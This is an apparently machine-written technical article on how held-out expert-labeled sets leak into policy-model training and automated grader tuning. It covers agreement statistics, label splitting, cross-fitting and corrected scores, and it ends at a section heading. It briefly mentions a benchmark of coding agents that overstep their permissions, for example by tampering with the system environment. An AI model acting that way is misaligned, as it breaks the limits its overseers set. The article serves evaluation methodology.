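# Leakage of held-out expert-labeled sets into model training and grader development

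## What an expert-labeled set is for and when it counts as held out

An automated grader is an AI model that scores the outputs of another AI model. Developers rely on graders because language models now write long free-form answers, such as medical advice or mathematical arguments. A fixed answer key cannot mark these answers, and experts cannot read them as fast as models produce them. The grader may be a general language model working from a written prompt, or a model trained for the job. To check how far they can trust the grader, developers compare its verdicts with those of physicians, scientists or other experts on a small collection of items, called the calibration set. The comparison is meaningful only if the set played no part in developing the grader. Leakage is any route by which information about the set reaches the grader. Stolen files can cause it, and so can a developer who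 checks the grader's score on the set too often.

### How a grader scores a model

In reinforcement learning, the model that writes the answers is called the policy model. Each case in HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, pairs a health conversation with a rubric, a list of criteria that physicians wrote for that conversation. The rubric gives points for good content and negative points for dangerous content. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of these conversations to Japanese medicine, with about 13 criteria per conversation. For each criterion, the grader receives the conversation, the policy model's answer and the criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". In a case about acute chest pain, an answer that says to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number, earns nine points. The score for a case is the total points earned divided by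 the most an answer could earn, and the policy model's overall score is the average over cases.

In an evaluation, that number goes into a results table. In training, the policy model writes many answers, the grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A grader's mistakes do more damage in training because the policy model drifts toward whatever the grader overrates. Some graders pick the better of two answers instead of scoring each one separately. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) notes that developers need human labels in both cases to estimate the grader's errors.

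Those errors can bias a grader's scores even when averaged over many answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a grader that passes 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. If a policy model is right half the time, this grader will pass 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 60% of its answers. If the policy model is right 90% of the time, the grader will pass only 84%. The grader therefore overstates the weaker model's accuracy and understates the stronger one's, and its scores alone don't reveal this. Developers can use expert labels to detect the bias and to correct the scores. The next section covers the correction method along with the division of labels.

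### What agreement and kappa measure

Suppose a team has 200 medical questions, each with one answer from a policy model and a physician panel's verdict on whether that answer is acceptable. The team also has a grader whose true agreement with the physicians is 80%, meaning it would match their verdict on 80% of an unlimited supply of similar items. The team can measure agreement only on its 200 items, and that figure varies by chance with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points. If no items had leaked into training or grader development, the measured agreement would fall between 74.5% and 85.5% in about 95 of 100 such tests.

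An 80% grader is realistic. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used graders on medical tasks. Across the 13 studies it used to compare graders with experts, agreement ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%.

Raw agreement can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, tested graders for a medical assistant meant for midwives in Zanzibar. A dummy grader that always answered "met" agreed with the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time, compared with 81.6% for the grader Ren chose. But on the criteria that physicians had marked "not met", the dummy was right 0% of the time and the chosen grader 67.9%.

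Cohen's kappa is the usual remedy. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the grader and the experts gave verdicts at their usual rates but without regard to the item. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance, which is the score of Ren's dummy. In the 200-question example, if the physicians and the grader each accept half the answers, Pₑ is 0.5 and 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. If each accepts 80% of the answers, Pₑ rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.375.

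Kappa can mislead when one label is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, reports that one grader had a kappa of 0.85 on improper file reading but −0.01 on tampering with the system environment. Tampering was so rare that Pₑ was close to 1, and a few disagreements were enough to bring kappa below zero even though raw agreement was high. It seems safest to report agreement separately for the answers experts accepted and those they rejected, as Ren does, alongside any single number.

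A grader's kappa is commonly judged against the agreement among the experts themselves, as *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) does with five annotators. In the Japanese study, two physicians independently judging the same answers gave the same verdict on only 75.6% of criteria, a kappa of 0.51, while the chosen grader reached a kappa of 0.70 against the final labels. The final labels came from a review that settled the physicians' disagreements, so the grader was compared with cleaner labels than either physician was, and its higher kappa doesn't show that it outperforms physicians. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that pooled labels often make graders appear to match or surpass people. Li and colleagues cite a grader that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time and with the majority of experts 51% of the time. Good agreement on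 one criterion is also weak evidence of good agreement on another, so *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, calls for checking graders against physicians criterion by criterion.

### Held out means independent

A calibration set is held out from a grader or a model if nobody used it to produce that grader or model, either directly or through choices it informed. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a score on held-out data is a valid estimate of true accuracy because the thing under test is independent of the data. If the team finishes its grader before drawing the 200 items, each item is a fresh draw with an 80% chance of a match, and scores would average 80% over many such tests. If the items helped shape the grader, they are no longer independent of it, and neither the 80% average nor the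 2.8-point standard error holds.

A grader must be independent of the particular items in the set, but it can know their subject. For example, a grader that learned cardiology from textbooks is still independent of a set of cardiology items, unless someone adjusted it until it got one of those items right.

Keeping a labeled set secret is therefore not enough to keep it held out. Suppose a team builds two graders, each with a true agreement of 80%, and tests both on 200 items that no outsider has seen and that have never entered a prompt or training run. The team keeps the grader with the higher score. If the two graders' errors are unrelated, the winner's score will average 81.6%, because the team picks whichever grader happened to do better on those items. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, compares the general problem to a cartoon in which scientists test one color of jelly bean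 after another for a link with acne until one passes by luck.

If the list of candidates is fixed in advance, a statistician can allow for the number tried. Dwork and colleagues study the harder case of adaptive reuse, where people choose each new version based on earlier scores on the same set. Developers do this routinely when they tune a setting, decide when to stop training, or rewrite a prompt after a bad result.

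In the Japanese study, Hisada and colleagues compared nine grader configurations on 997 physician-labeled criteria, chose one partly for its high agreement, and reported its agreement on those same labels. Strictly speaking, the set was not held out, because they used it to choose the grader. The practical harm is probably slight, since the chosen configuration scored 0.851 on their main measure, the next two scored 0.850 and 0.847, and the team also wanted a grader it could run locally.

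A public set can be held out for a while. *MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 language models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held that year. Anyone could read the problems after a competition, but a model finished before it could not have trained on them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later account of the same project, reports that models' results on editions from before and after their release are almost always very consistent. This is decent evidence that contamination, the presence of test items or close versions of them in a model's training data, has stayed low. The protection lasts only until developers collect new training data from the web, which may include the problems. A set is therefore held out only relative to the model or grader it assesses, and the same 200 items can be held out from the grader a team built in March but not from the one it built in June.

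### What leaks, and into what

The prompts, experts' reference answers, rubrics, and expert labels in a calibration set can leak separately, and so can the aggregate scores from each test. They can reach the policy model, the grader, or the people who choose between versions.

| What leaks | Into the policy model | Into the grader | Into developers' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts alone | The model practices on the test questions; its score may rise even without the official answers | The grader's instructions come to fit these topics; agreement may rise a little | Developers collect data for these questions and neglect others |
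| Reference answers with their prompts | The model can repeat answers; its score overstates its ability | The grader memorizes what a right answer looks like on these items; agreement looks too high | Developers fix the particular misses they can see |
| Rubrics | The model writes to the listed criteria and may neglect what the list omits | The grader learns how to read these criteria and may do worse on new ones | Developers turn the criteria into instructions for the policy model |
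| Expert labels | Answers that experts approved become examples to imitate | The grader reproduces the verdicts; its apparent reliability is too high | Developers rewrite the grader's prompt around its known errors |
| Aggregate scores | No direct effect, but the surviving version is the one the set favored | The same, with the surviving grader | Developers keep whichever version got lucky |

Developers can give a grader the rubric or reference answer for each item it grades without causing leakage, provided the grader will also get this information for new items. Leakage occurs when they have trained or adjusted the grader on those particular rubrics and answers.

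Leaks into the grader and leaks into the policy model distort different measurements. Suppose the labels for 50 of the team's 200 items were included in the grader's training data, and the grader now reproduces them perfectly. If it matches the expert labels on 80% of the other 150, its measured agreement is 170 out of 200, or 85%, but its agreement on new items is still 80%. The policy model has not changed, but the team now trusts the grader's scores for it more than it should.

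Now suppose that 50 prompts with their reference answers slipped into the policy model's training data instead. If the model gives acceptable answers to 60% of new questions and to all 50 leaked ones, it will succeed on 140 of the 200, or 70%. Physicians would also score it at 70%, so improving the grader cannot remove the 10-point error. The grader's measured agreement with the physicians will not change as long as the team computes it on the old, stored answers. If the physicians label fresh answers from the contaminated model, the set will contain fewer bad answers, and the team will learn less about how its grader handles them.

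These leaks happen in four ways. A team may use the same labels to build its grader and to test it. It may also test against the set repeatedly, using each score to decide what to change next. Publishing the set exposes it to programs that scrape the web for training text. Finally, someone at the company may put the items, or paraphrases of them, into a training dataset, either by accident or because good expert data is scarce.

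### Why expert sets are small, and what that does

Li and colleagues describe expert labeling as slow and expensive, and the sizes of real calibration sets are consistent with this. *MedConsultBench* (2026), which tests medical consultation agents, has two board-certified clinicians label 200 instances for each measure that depends on a grader. That is 400 expert judgments per measure before anyone resolves the disagreements. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) checked its grader on 159 items. Three chief physicians judged every criterion without seeing one another's verdicts or the grader's, and none of them had helped to write the rubrics. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), on rare-disease case reports, measured agreement on 30 paired assessments. Some sets are much larger. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, tested its grader on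 82,500 rubric decisions about answers from 11 models that were not represented in the grader's training data. But many decisions can come from one case. The 997 labels in the Japanese study come from only 77 conversations, and verdicts on the same answer tend to be correlated, so they carry less information than 997 unrelated labels would.

For the team with 200 items, halving the 2.8-point standard error would take 800 labels and four times as much of the physicians' time. Reusing the original 200 requires no new labels, and Fiedler cites practitioner guidance that recommends rerunning the same human-labeled data whenever the grader changes. This is a sensible way to catch a grader that has broken, but it is no longer a held-out test once developers use the results to choose which grader to keep.

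Leakage is also harder to detect with a small set. The grader that had memorized 50 labels scored 85%, but a clean 80% grader can reach that by chance, since its score would typically fall between 74.5% and 85.5%. The team could not distinguish the two graders from the score alone.

Contamination of a policy model can be just as hard to notice. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) discloses that a training dataset built for Soofi S, a German and English language model, contained paraphrased test questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts. The developers had meant the dataset to paraphrase only the training portions of 25 standard benchmarks. Their monitoring during training showed only a slow rise that looked like real improvement, and outsiders found the questions by reading the published dataset. The developers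 withdrew their GPQA scores.

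## Separating the labels that build a grader from those that test it

A team with 200 labels from physicians can use them to improve its grader, by studying where the grader and the physicians disagree, or to test it, by measuring how often they agree. A label that has helped to improve the grader is no longer a fair test of it. This is easier to overlook when the labels only influenced the wording of a prompt or the choice of a single number than when they were used to train a model.

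### How a grader absorbs its test labels

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a small specialized dataset. It stores the labels in the grader's weights, which is how the grader in the earlier example could reproduce 50 of them perfectly. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) notes that testing a predictor on the labels it was trained on biases the result.

Many developers put labeled examples in their grader's prompt instead of training it. If the test includes those examples, the grader can copy their verdicts, which inflates agreement just as memorized training labels do. Leaving the examples out of the test solves that problem, but choosing the examples can also leak labels. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) describes optimizers that try many subsets of examples and keep the one that works best. The labels used to score those trials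 shape the grader even if they never appear in its prompt.

Prompt edits also carry label information into a grader, but less visibly. Suppose a developer sees that the physicians rejected an answer for ignoring a drug interaction, and adds a rule about drug interactions to the grader's prompt. The rule may help on new items, or it may fit only the case that inspired it. Retesting on the same items can't distinguish the two, since agreement rises either way. Software can also edit the prompt. In one of the optimizers that Kleinkop and colleagues tested, a stronger model reads a batch of labeled records and writes twelve candidate rubrics. The optimizer then scores the candidates and the current rubric on the same set of items, and puts the highest-scoring rubric into the prompt. If both steps use the same labels, those labels influence the grader twice, first through the records the stronger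 model reads and then through the scores used to choose a rubric.

The last route is the decision threshold. When a grader produces a numerical score, developers choose the cutoff above which an answer passes. Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this choice in *AutoRefine*, using a grader that judged code changes written by an AI agent. Their test set had 85 tasks, 13 of which the agent had failed, and they measured agreement using Scott's pi, a chance-corrected statistic much like kappa. The original prompt scored 0.33 with a threshold chosen on training data and 0.42 with the best threshold for the test set. They calculated the second figure to show that their improved prompt, at 0.60, beat anything a threshold alone could achieve. A team that carelessly chose its threshold on the test set would have reported 0.42 as the grader's real agreement.

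### Dividing the labels into three parts

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends dividing the labels into three parts. Developers use the tuning part (10–20% of the labels) to read errors and rewrite the prompt as often as they like. They use the selection part (40–60%) to compare a fixed list of finished candidates, and they keep the locked part (20–30%) for one final test of the winner.

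The selection part is separate because picking the highest scorer among several prompts inflates its score, as the next section explains. Developers often skip this separation. *SPEAR* (2026), which presents a prompt optimizer, reports using the same items to guide the optimizer and to test it on one reasoning benchmark, following the convention of an earlier optimizer. The selection part also has to be large enough to distinguish the candidates. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts each got 16 of 24 development items right, then differed by 8.34 percentage points on 120 held-out items. With 24 items and a score of 67%, the standard error is almost 10 points, so the tie was very weak evidence that the prompts were equally good.

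For the team with 200 labels, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Group related items, such as several answers to one prompt.
2. Assign whole groups at random to the three parts, checking that each part has enough accepted and rejected answers. A reasonable division is 40 items for tuning, 80 for selection and 80 locked.
3. Store the locked labels where nobody working on the grader can read them.
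4. Use the tuning part freely to write prompts, choose examples or train.
5. Freeze a short list of candidates, including the underlying model and the threshold for each, and choose one on the selection part.
6. Run the chosen grader once on the locked part and report the result, even if it is disappointing.

The guide's percentages would lock only 40 to 60 of the 200 labels. The standard error for an 80% grader would then be 5.2 to 6.3 points, so the example locks 80 labels instead. A percentage that suits 2,000 labels can leave too few when there are only 200.

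Grouping matters because a random split of individual items can put near-copies on both sides. Suppose three of the 200 items are different answers to one question about a patient taking warfarin, a blood thinner. A developer who sees two of them during tuning may write a rule about warfarin that also helps the grader score the third, which is in the locked set. The locked score would then rise even if the grader were no better on other patients. The same can happen with different questions based on one source case, so all items from a case should go into the same part.

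Whether to group items by author depends on how the team will use the grader. A grader can learn an individual physician's habits, such as always rejecting answers that omit a follow-up date. This is legitimate if the same physicians will set the standard for future items. If the grader has to work with other physicians' rubrics, the team should keep each author's items together, so that the locked part contains only authors whose items were not used to build the grader.

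Another useful way to separate the labels is by when they were collected. For one hiring tool, *SPEAR* used 94 items from one annotation batch for training and 130 from a batch collected two weeks later for validation. It is safest to label the locked items only after freezing the grader, because then their labels can't be used to tune it.

### What held-out tests found in four graders

Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, labeled their test items after freezing the grader's prompt. They studied whether language models describe data less faithfully when the data contradict the models' prior knowledge. Nine models turned small sets of facts into sentences in four languages, and a grader rated each output's faithfulness from 1 to 5. The researchers labeled 540 outputs and repeatedly revised the grader's prompt to match those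 labels, running each version only on DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview. They then froze the prompt, labeled another 108 outputs chosen by the same design, and tried the prompt on other models. The table gives weighted kappa, which penalizes large misses more than small ones, and the share of exact matches.

| Model running the grader prompt | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Kappa, 108 held-out items | Exact matches, tuning | Exact matches, held-out |
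|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

Kochelka and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek grader overfitted, meaning that the prompt fit peculiarities of the 540 items. Exact matches rose for every other grader, so the new items were probably not harder, and DeepSeek was the only model whose mistakes had guided the prompt edits. Both facts support the suspicion, but the evidence is still a little weak. With 108 held-out items, DeepSeek's 6.7-point fall in exact matches is only about 1.3 standard errors, and DeepSeek was already the weakest grader on the tuning items. The team chose Kimi for the study, partly because of its price.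 That choice also used results on the 108 items, so Kimi's 0.711 is no longer strictly a held-out score, though the inflation should be small with so few candidates.

The choice of grader changed the study's main result. On the full data, Kimi's ratings were 0.049 points lower for statements based on false facts than for those based on true ones, while DeepSeek's were 0.177 points lower. If the team had kept DeepSeek, the grader it tuned, it would have reported an effect more than three times as large.

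*AutoRefine* used an automated loop to edit the grader's prompt. Shahidi and colleagues split their benchmark by task into 127 training, 85 validation and 85 test items. The labels came from software tests rather than experts, but the division works the same way. The loop rewrote the prompt after reading disagreements on the training items, and results on the validation items determined which version to keep. On the test items, agreement rose from 0.36 (with the default threshold) to 0.60. The team then updated a grader already in use at Meta, using 125 code changes for training, 27 for selection and 17 for an independent test. Agreement on the 17 rose from 0.16 to 0.51, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from 0.00 to 0.74. Pooling the 17 with 26 of the selection items narrowed the interval to between 0.03 and 0.61, but those 26 had already been used to choose the prompt. The team reported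 both results, which seems right.

The same update made the grader worse on older work. On 16 code changes from earlier versions of the agent's workflow, agreement fell from 0.50 to −0.02. The team would have missed this drop if the locked part had contained only current work, and would have rejected a useful update if it had contained only old work.

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) had far fewer labels for its grader. Five experts scored an AI assistant's answers to 30 questions on four qualities, such as completeness. An optimizer received 20 of the labeled answers to use as prompt examples, and the other 10 formed the test set. The grader's average alignment with the experts, which gives half credit for a near miss, rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Ten answers with four scores each make 40 scores, so the gain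 amounts to five half-point improvements.

The 20/10 split also did not fully separate the prompt examples from the test questions. The team had already used all 30 questions to choose Gemini 3.1 Pro over three other models. The 30 came from a pool of 100, made up of 20 original questions and four rephrasings of each. Any 30 questions from that pool must include different wordings of the same original, so a test question could easily be a rewording of a prompt example. Assigning all five wordings of a question to the same side would have prevented this overlap.

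Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) provide the most reassuring case in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. Their grader detects sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user when the situation calls for correction. They put 27 of their 126 expert-labeled cases in the grader's prompt as examples and tested it on the other 99, where it matched the experts on 92 (92.9%). In a separate check on 299 prompt-response pairs, none of which reused a prompt from the original collection, it matched the majority of three annotators on 275 (92.0%). Such similar results on separately built sets are decent evidence that the 27 examples did not just teach the grader to do well on the other 99 cases.

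### What locking labels costs, and how cross-fitting recovers some of it

Locking away 80 of the 200 labels for testing leaves the team with fewer labels to learn from and a less precise agreement score than testing on all 200. For a grader with 80% true agreement, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 80) = 0.045, or 4.5 points, compared with 2.8 points for all 200. With 80 labels, the grader would typically score between 71% and 89%. Tuning and testing on all 200 would give a narrower interval, but it could be centered on an inflated score. If tuning raised measured agreement to 88% while true agreement stayed at 80%, the usual 95% interval would run from about 83% to 93% and exclude the true value.

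Cross-fitting lets every label serve both purposes without ever testing a grader on a label that built it. With five folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the 200 items into five folds of 40, keeping related items together.
2. Set fold 1 aside and run the entire tuning procedure on the other 160 items, including any choice of examples, prompt or threshold.
3. Use the resulting grader to score the 40 items in fold 1.
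4. Return to the original starting prompt and repeat the process with fold 2 set aside, then folds 3, 4 and 5.
5. Pool the 200 verdicts and compare them with the experts' labels.

If 160 verdicts match, the estimate is 80%, with a standard error of again roughly 2.8 points. The standard error is approximate because any two of the five graders share most of their tuning labels. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) developed a modified scheme in *Cross-validation* to get accurate intervals in this situation.

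The main limit of cross-fitting is that the 80% doesn't measure any one grader's agreement. If the true agreement of the five graders is 84%, 82%, 80%, 78% and 76%, cross-fitting estimates their average, which describes how well the tuning procedure tends to work. The team will probably then run the procedure once more on all 200 labels and deploy the resulting prompt, which could be better or worse than the average. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani proved for linear models that cross-validation estimates the average error over many training sets, not the error of the model in hand. *A Honest Cross-Validation Estimator for Prediction Performance* (2025) makes the same point about cross-validation in general. A team that needs a trustworthy number for one particular prompt still needs a locked part of the labels to test it on.

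Cross-fitting also works better with an automated optimizer, which can restart from the original prompt five times, than with a human developer, who can't forget the disagreements from fold 1 while working on fold 2. The team would need five developers who don't share what they learn. Scoring a finished prompt fold by fold doesn't help either. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* explains, the prompt will normally give the same verdicts however the items are divided.

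### How leaked labels spoil a corrected score

Inflated agreement does further harm when developers use it to correct the policy model's score. The correction that Lee and colleagues apply comes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. It needs the grader's sensitivity, the share of acceptable answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of unacceptable answers it rejects. If q is the share of all answers that the grader passes, the estimated true pass rate p is:

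p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Acceptable answers contribute p × sensitivity to the pass rate q, and unacceptable ones contribute (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Setting q equal to the sum of these terms and solving for p gives the correction formula.

Suppose the team's grader has a true sensitivity of 0.85 and specificity of 0.80, and the policy model gives acceptable answers to only 10% of a hard set of questions. The grader agrees with the physicians on 80.5% of these answers, close to the usual 80%, but it passes 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 26.5% of them. With the correct error rates, the formula gives the true rate of acceptable answers, (0.265 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.065 / 0.65 = 10%.

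Suppose the team had tuned its grader on the same labels it used to estimate the error rates. A grader that had memorized two-thirds of the acceptable answers and three-fifths of the unacceptable ones would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.92. The formula would then give (0.265 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.185 / 0.87, or 21%. The team would report about twice the model's true success rate and believe it had already removed the grader's bias.

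Inflated specificity causes most of the damage. The result would be 24% if only the specificity were inflated, and 8.7% if only the sensitivity were. When a policy model usually fails, most of the answers the grader could misjudge are unacceptable ones, so the labels on those answers need the most protection. Leaked error rates also make real progress look smaller. If the policy model improved from 10% to 20%, the correction using leaked error rates would show a rise from 21.3% to 28.7%, or 7.5 points instead of 10.

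The confidence interval does not reveal the leak. With 100 acceptable and 100 unacceptable answers in the calibration set and a very large number of graded answers, the standard variance formula gives the leaked estimate a 95% interval of about 16% to 26%. An estimate from 80 locked labels, half acceptable and half unacceptable, has a standard error of 8.8 points and an interval of 0% to 27%. The wrong estimate therefore looks far more precise than the right one. Lee and colleagues recommend choosing the mix of labels to suit the problem. With 70 unacceptable and 10 acceptable answers in the locked part, the standard error would fall to 6.8 points.

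Even that may not justify using the grader. If the physicians labeled 80 fresh answers from the policy model instead, the standard error would be 3.4 points. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on model answers, Lee and colleagues found that none of the graders they tested was yet accurate enough for corrected grading to beat using the same labels directly. The correction is more attractive when one set of labels will serve many policy models, but the team then has to assume that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same for each model. The models' pass rates can differ.

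### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference is a more general correction that also covers numerical scores and quantities other than averages. In its simplest form, developers take the grader's average score on a large number of unlabeled answers and subtract its average error on the labeled ones:

estimate = average grader score on unlabeled answers − average of (grader score − expert label) on labeled answers

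In the example, the grader passes 26.5% of the unlabeled answers. On a labeled sample of the same kind, it would also pass about 26.5%, while the physicians would accept 10%. The grader's average error is 16.5 points, and subtracting that from 26.5% leaves 10%. Chernozhukov, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions*, show that this type of estimate is unbiased for any predictor fixed in advance, however inaccurate. A poor grader makes the estimate noisier, but not systematically too high or too low.

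The guarantee fails when the labels were used to build the grader. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that if the grader reproduces all of them, every error on the labeled answers is zero and there is nothing to subtract, so the team would report the uncorrected 26.5%. With the partial memorization described above, the grader would pass 16.7% of the labeled answers, and the estimate would be 26.5 − 6.7 = 19.8%. Lee and colleagues show that this correction, unlike the Rogan-Gladen formula, can be biased even without leakage if the labeled and unlabeled answers have different pass rates.

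Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the correction with cross-fitting. They divide n labeled items into K folds and train K predictors, each without one fold. Every predictor scores all N unlabeled items, and each labeled item receives a score only from the predictor that never saw it. For an average, the estimate is:

θ̂ = (1/KN) Σⱼ Σᵢ fⱼ(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σⱼ Σ_{i in fold j} (fⱼ(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

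Here fⱼ is the predictor trained without fold j, X̃ᵢ is an unlabeled item, and Xᵢ and Yᵢ are a labeled item and its label. Because fⱼ was not trained on the unlabeled items or those in fold j, its average error is the same on both, and the subtraction removes it. *MEC* (2026) gives five or ten as the usual number of folds.

This lets the team partly avoid the limit of cross-fitting. If the team keeps all five graders and averages their scores on new answers, the correction applies to the graders it uses, and it doesn't need a separate figure for one final prompt. This requires five grading runs per answer.

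Zrnic and Candès tested cross-prediction on satellite images of the Amazon, estimating how much forest had disappeared between 2000 and 2015. They kept between 319 and 957 of 3,192 expert-grade labels, hid the rest, and repeated this 100 times. Cross-prediction gave narrower intervals than either the labels alone or a single split that used a tenth of the labels for tuning, and its 90% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. They also tried training on all the labels and correcting with the same ones. This gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often. The shortfall in coverage was moderate and shrank as the number of labels grew, so reusing labels is riskiest with the small sets that experts usually produce.

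Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that cross-fitted estimates are unbiased whatever algorithm builds the predictors, but their confidence intervals also require the predictors to converge to a common limit as the number of labels grows. This condition is hard to check for prompted graders, and a prompt optimizer that writes a very different rubric each time might not satisfy it. The closest test used language-model predictions of people's outcomes in a trial of monthly cash payments. With 10% of the outcomes labeled, the 95% intervals contained the full-data answer in 94.7% of repetitions on average. This result is encouraging, but those predictors combined language-model outputs with statistical models, which probably vary less from fold to fold than rewritten prompts do.

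### Preference leakage is a different problem

A grader can favor a policy model even when no labeled item has leaked. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied graders related to the model that wrote the policy model's training data. The two may be the same model, one may descend from the other, or they may belong to the same family. The policy model picks up the style of the model that wrote its training data, and the grader rewards that style because its own is similar.

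In the experiment that measured the effect, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts, and separate copies of two smaller models were trained on each set of answers. The three original models, called teachers, then graded the trained copies against each other in pairs. For each copy in a pair, the excess is the percentage by which its win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average win rate under the two teachers. If a copy wins 60% of comparisons graded by its own teacher and 40% of those graded by the other, its average is 50% and its excess is 10 percentage points, or 20% of the average. The preference leakage score is the mean of the two copies' percentage excesses.

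For copies trained by GPT-4o and Gemini, the score averaged 23.6% with one small model and 27.9% with the other. For Llama and Gemini, the averages were 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama, they were close to zero, so the effect is common but not universal. These scores compare graders with each other, not with human labels, so they can't show which grader was closer to the truth.

Splitting the labels does not prevent this bias, and a locked part may not reveal it. If the 200 labeled answers came from unrelated models, the grader could truly agree with the experts on 80% of them and still pass too many wrong answers from the policy model that a related model trained. Its specificity would be lower for that policy model than on the calibration set, so the Rogan-Gladen correction would leave the score too high. To detect the bias, the team needs expert labels on answers from the policy model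 it is grading.

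## Limiting how often developers consult the set

A labeled set can leak through its scores alone, even if nobody trains on the items or reads them, as the earlier example of two equally good graders showed. Some changes raise the score only by luck, so if developers keep every change that raises it and drop every change that lowers it, the grader gradually fits those particular items. How much this matters depends on how many versions the team tries, how similar they are, and whether earlier scores guide later versions.

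### The best of 50 equally good prompts

Suppose the team writes 50 grader prompts that all have a true agreement of 80%, and tests each one on the 200 items. The scores will scatter around 80% with a standard error of 2.83 points. The highest of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the top prompt will score about 80 + 2.25 × 2.83 = 86.4%. On new items, it will still agree with the physicians 80% of the time. If the team used only the 80-item selection part from the previous section, the standard error would be 4.5 points and the top score would be about 90%.

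This calculation assumes that the prompts make unrelated mistakes, but real prompts tend to fail on the same items, especially if they are rewordings of one original and run on the same model. Shared mistakes move all the scores up or down together, so only the remaining differences inflate the winner's score. If the errors of each pair of prompts have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). The table gives the winner's average score on 200 items when every prompt's true agreement is 80%.

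| Prompts tried | Unrelated errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6% | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 84.4% | 83.1% | 81.4% |
| 50 | 86.4% | 84.5% | 82.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.2% | 86.5% | 82.9% |

The team can estimate the correlation by comparing which items each prompt gets wrong. Fifty light rewordings of a prompt probably belong near the right-hand column, and 50 prompts for different underlying models further to the left.

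Choosing the top-scoring prompt is still sensible, because if some prompts really are better, the winner is likely to be one of them. Reporting its winning score as the grader's agreement with physicians is a mistake, which developers can avoid by testing only the winner on a locked part of the set.

### A bound for versions fixed in advance

If the team writes down all its versions before testing any of them, it can also widen its margin of error to allow for the number tried. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. For k versions tested on n items, the probability that any measured score misses its true value by more than ε is at most

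2k exp(−2ε²n)

The bound comes from adding up risks. A single version misses by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2ε²n), and the chance that at least one of k versions does so can't exceed k times that. Setting the total to 5% and solving for ε gives the margin that holds for all k versions at once with 95% confidence:

ε = √(ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n)

With 200 items, the margin is 9.6 points for one version and 13.8 points for 50. The 9.6 points exceeds the 5.5 points from the usual interval because the bound holds whatever the true agreement is and doesn't rely on a normal approximation. The margin grows slowly with the number of versions, reaching only 16.3 points for 1,000. Developers can therefore list many versions without widening the margin much, as long as nobody adds to the list after seeing a score.

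### Why the bound fails when scores guide the next version

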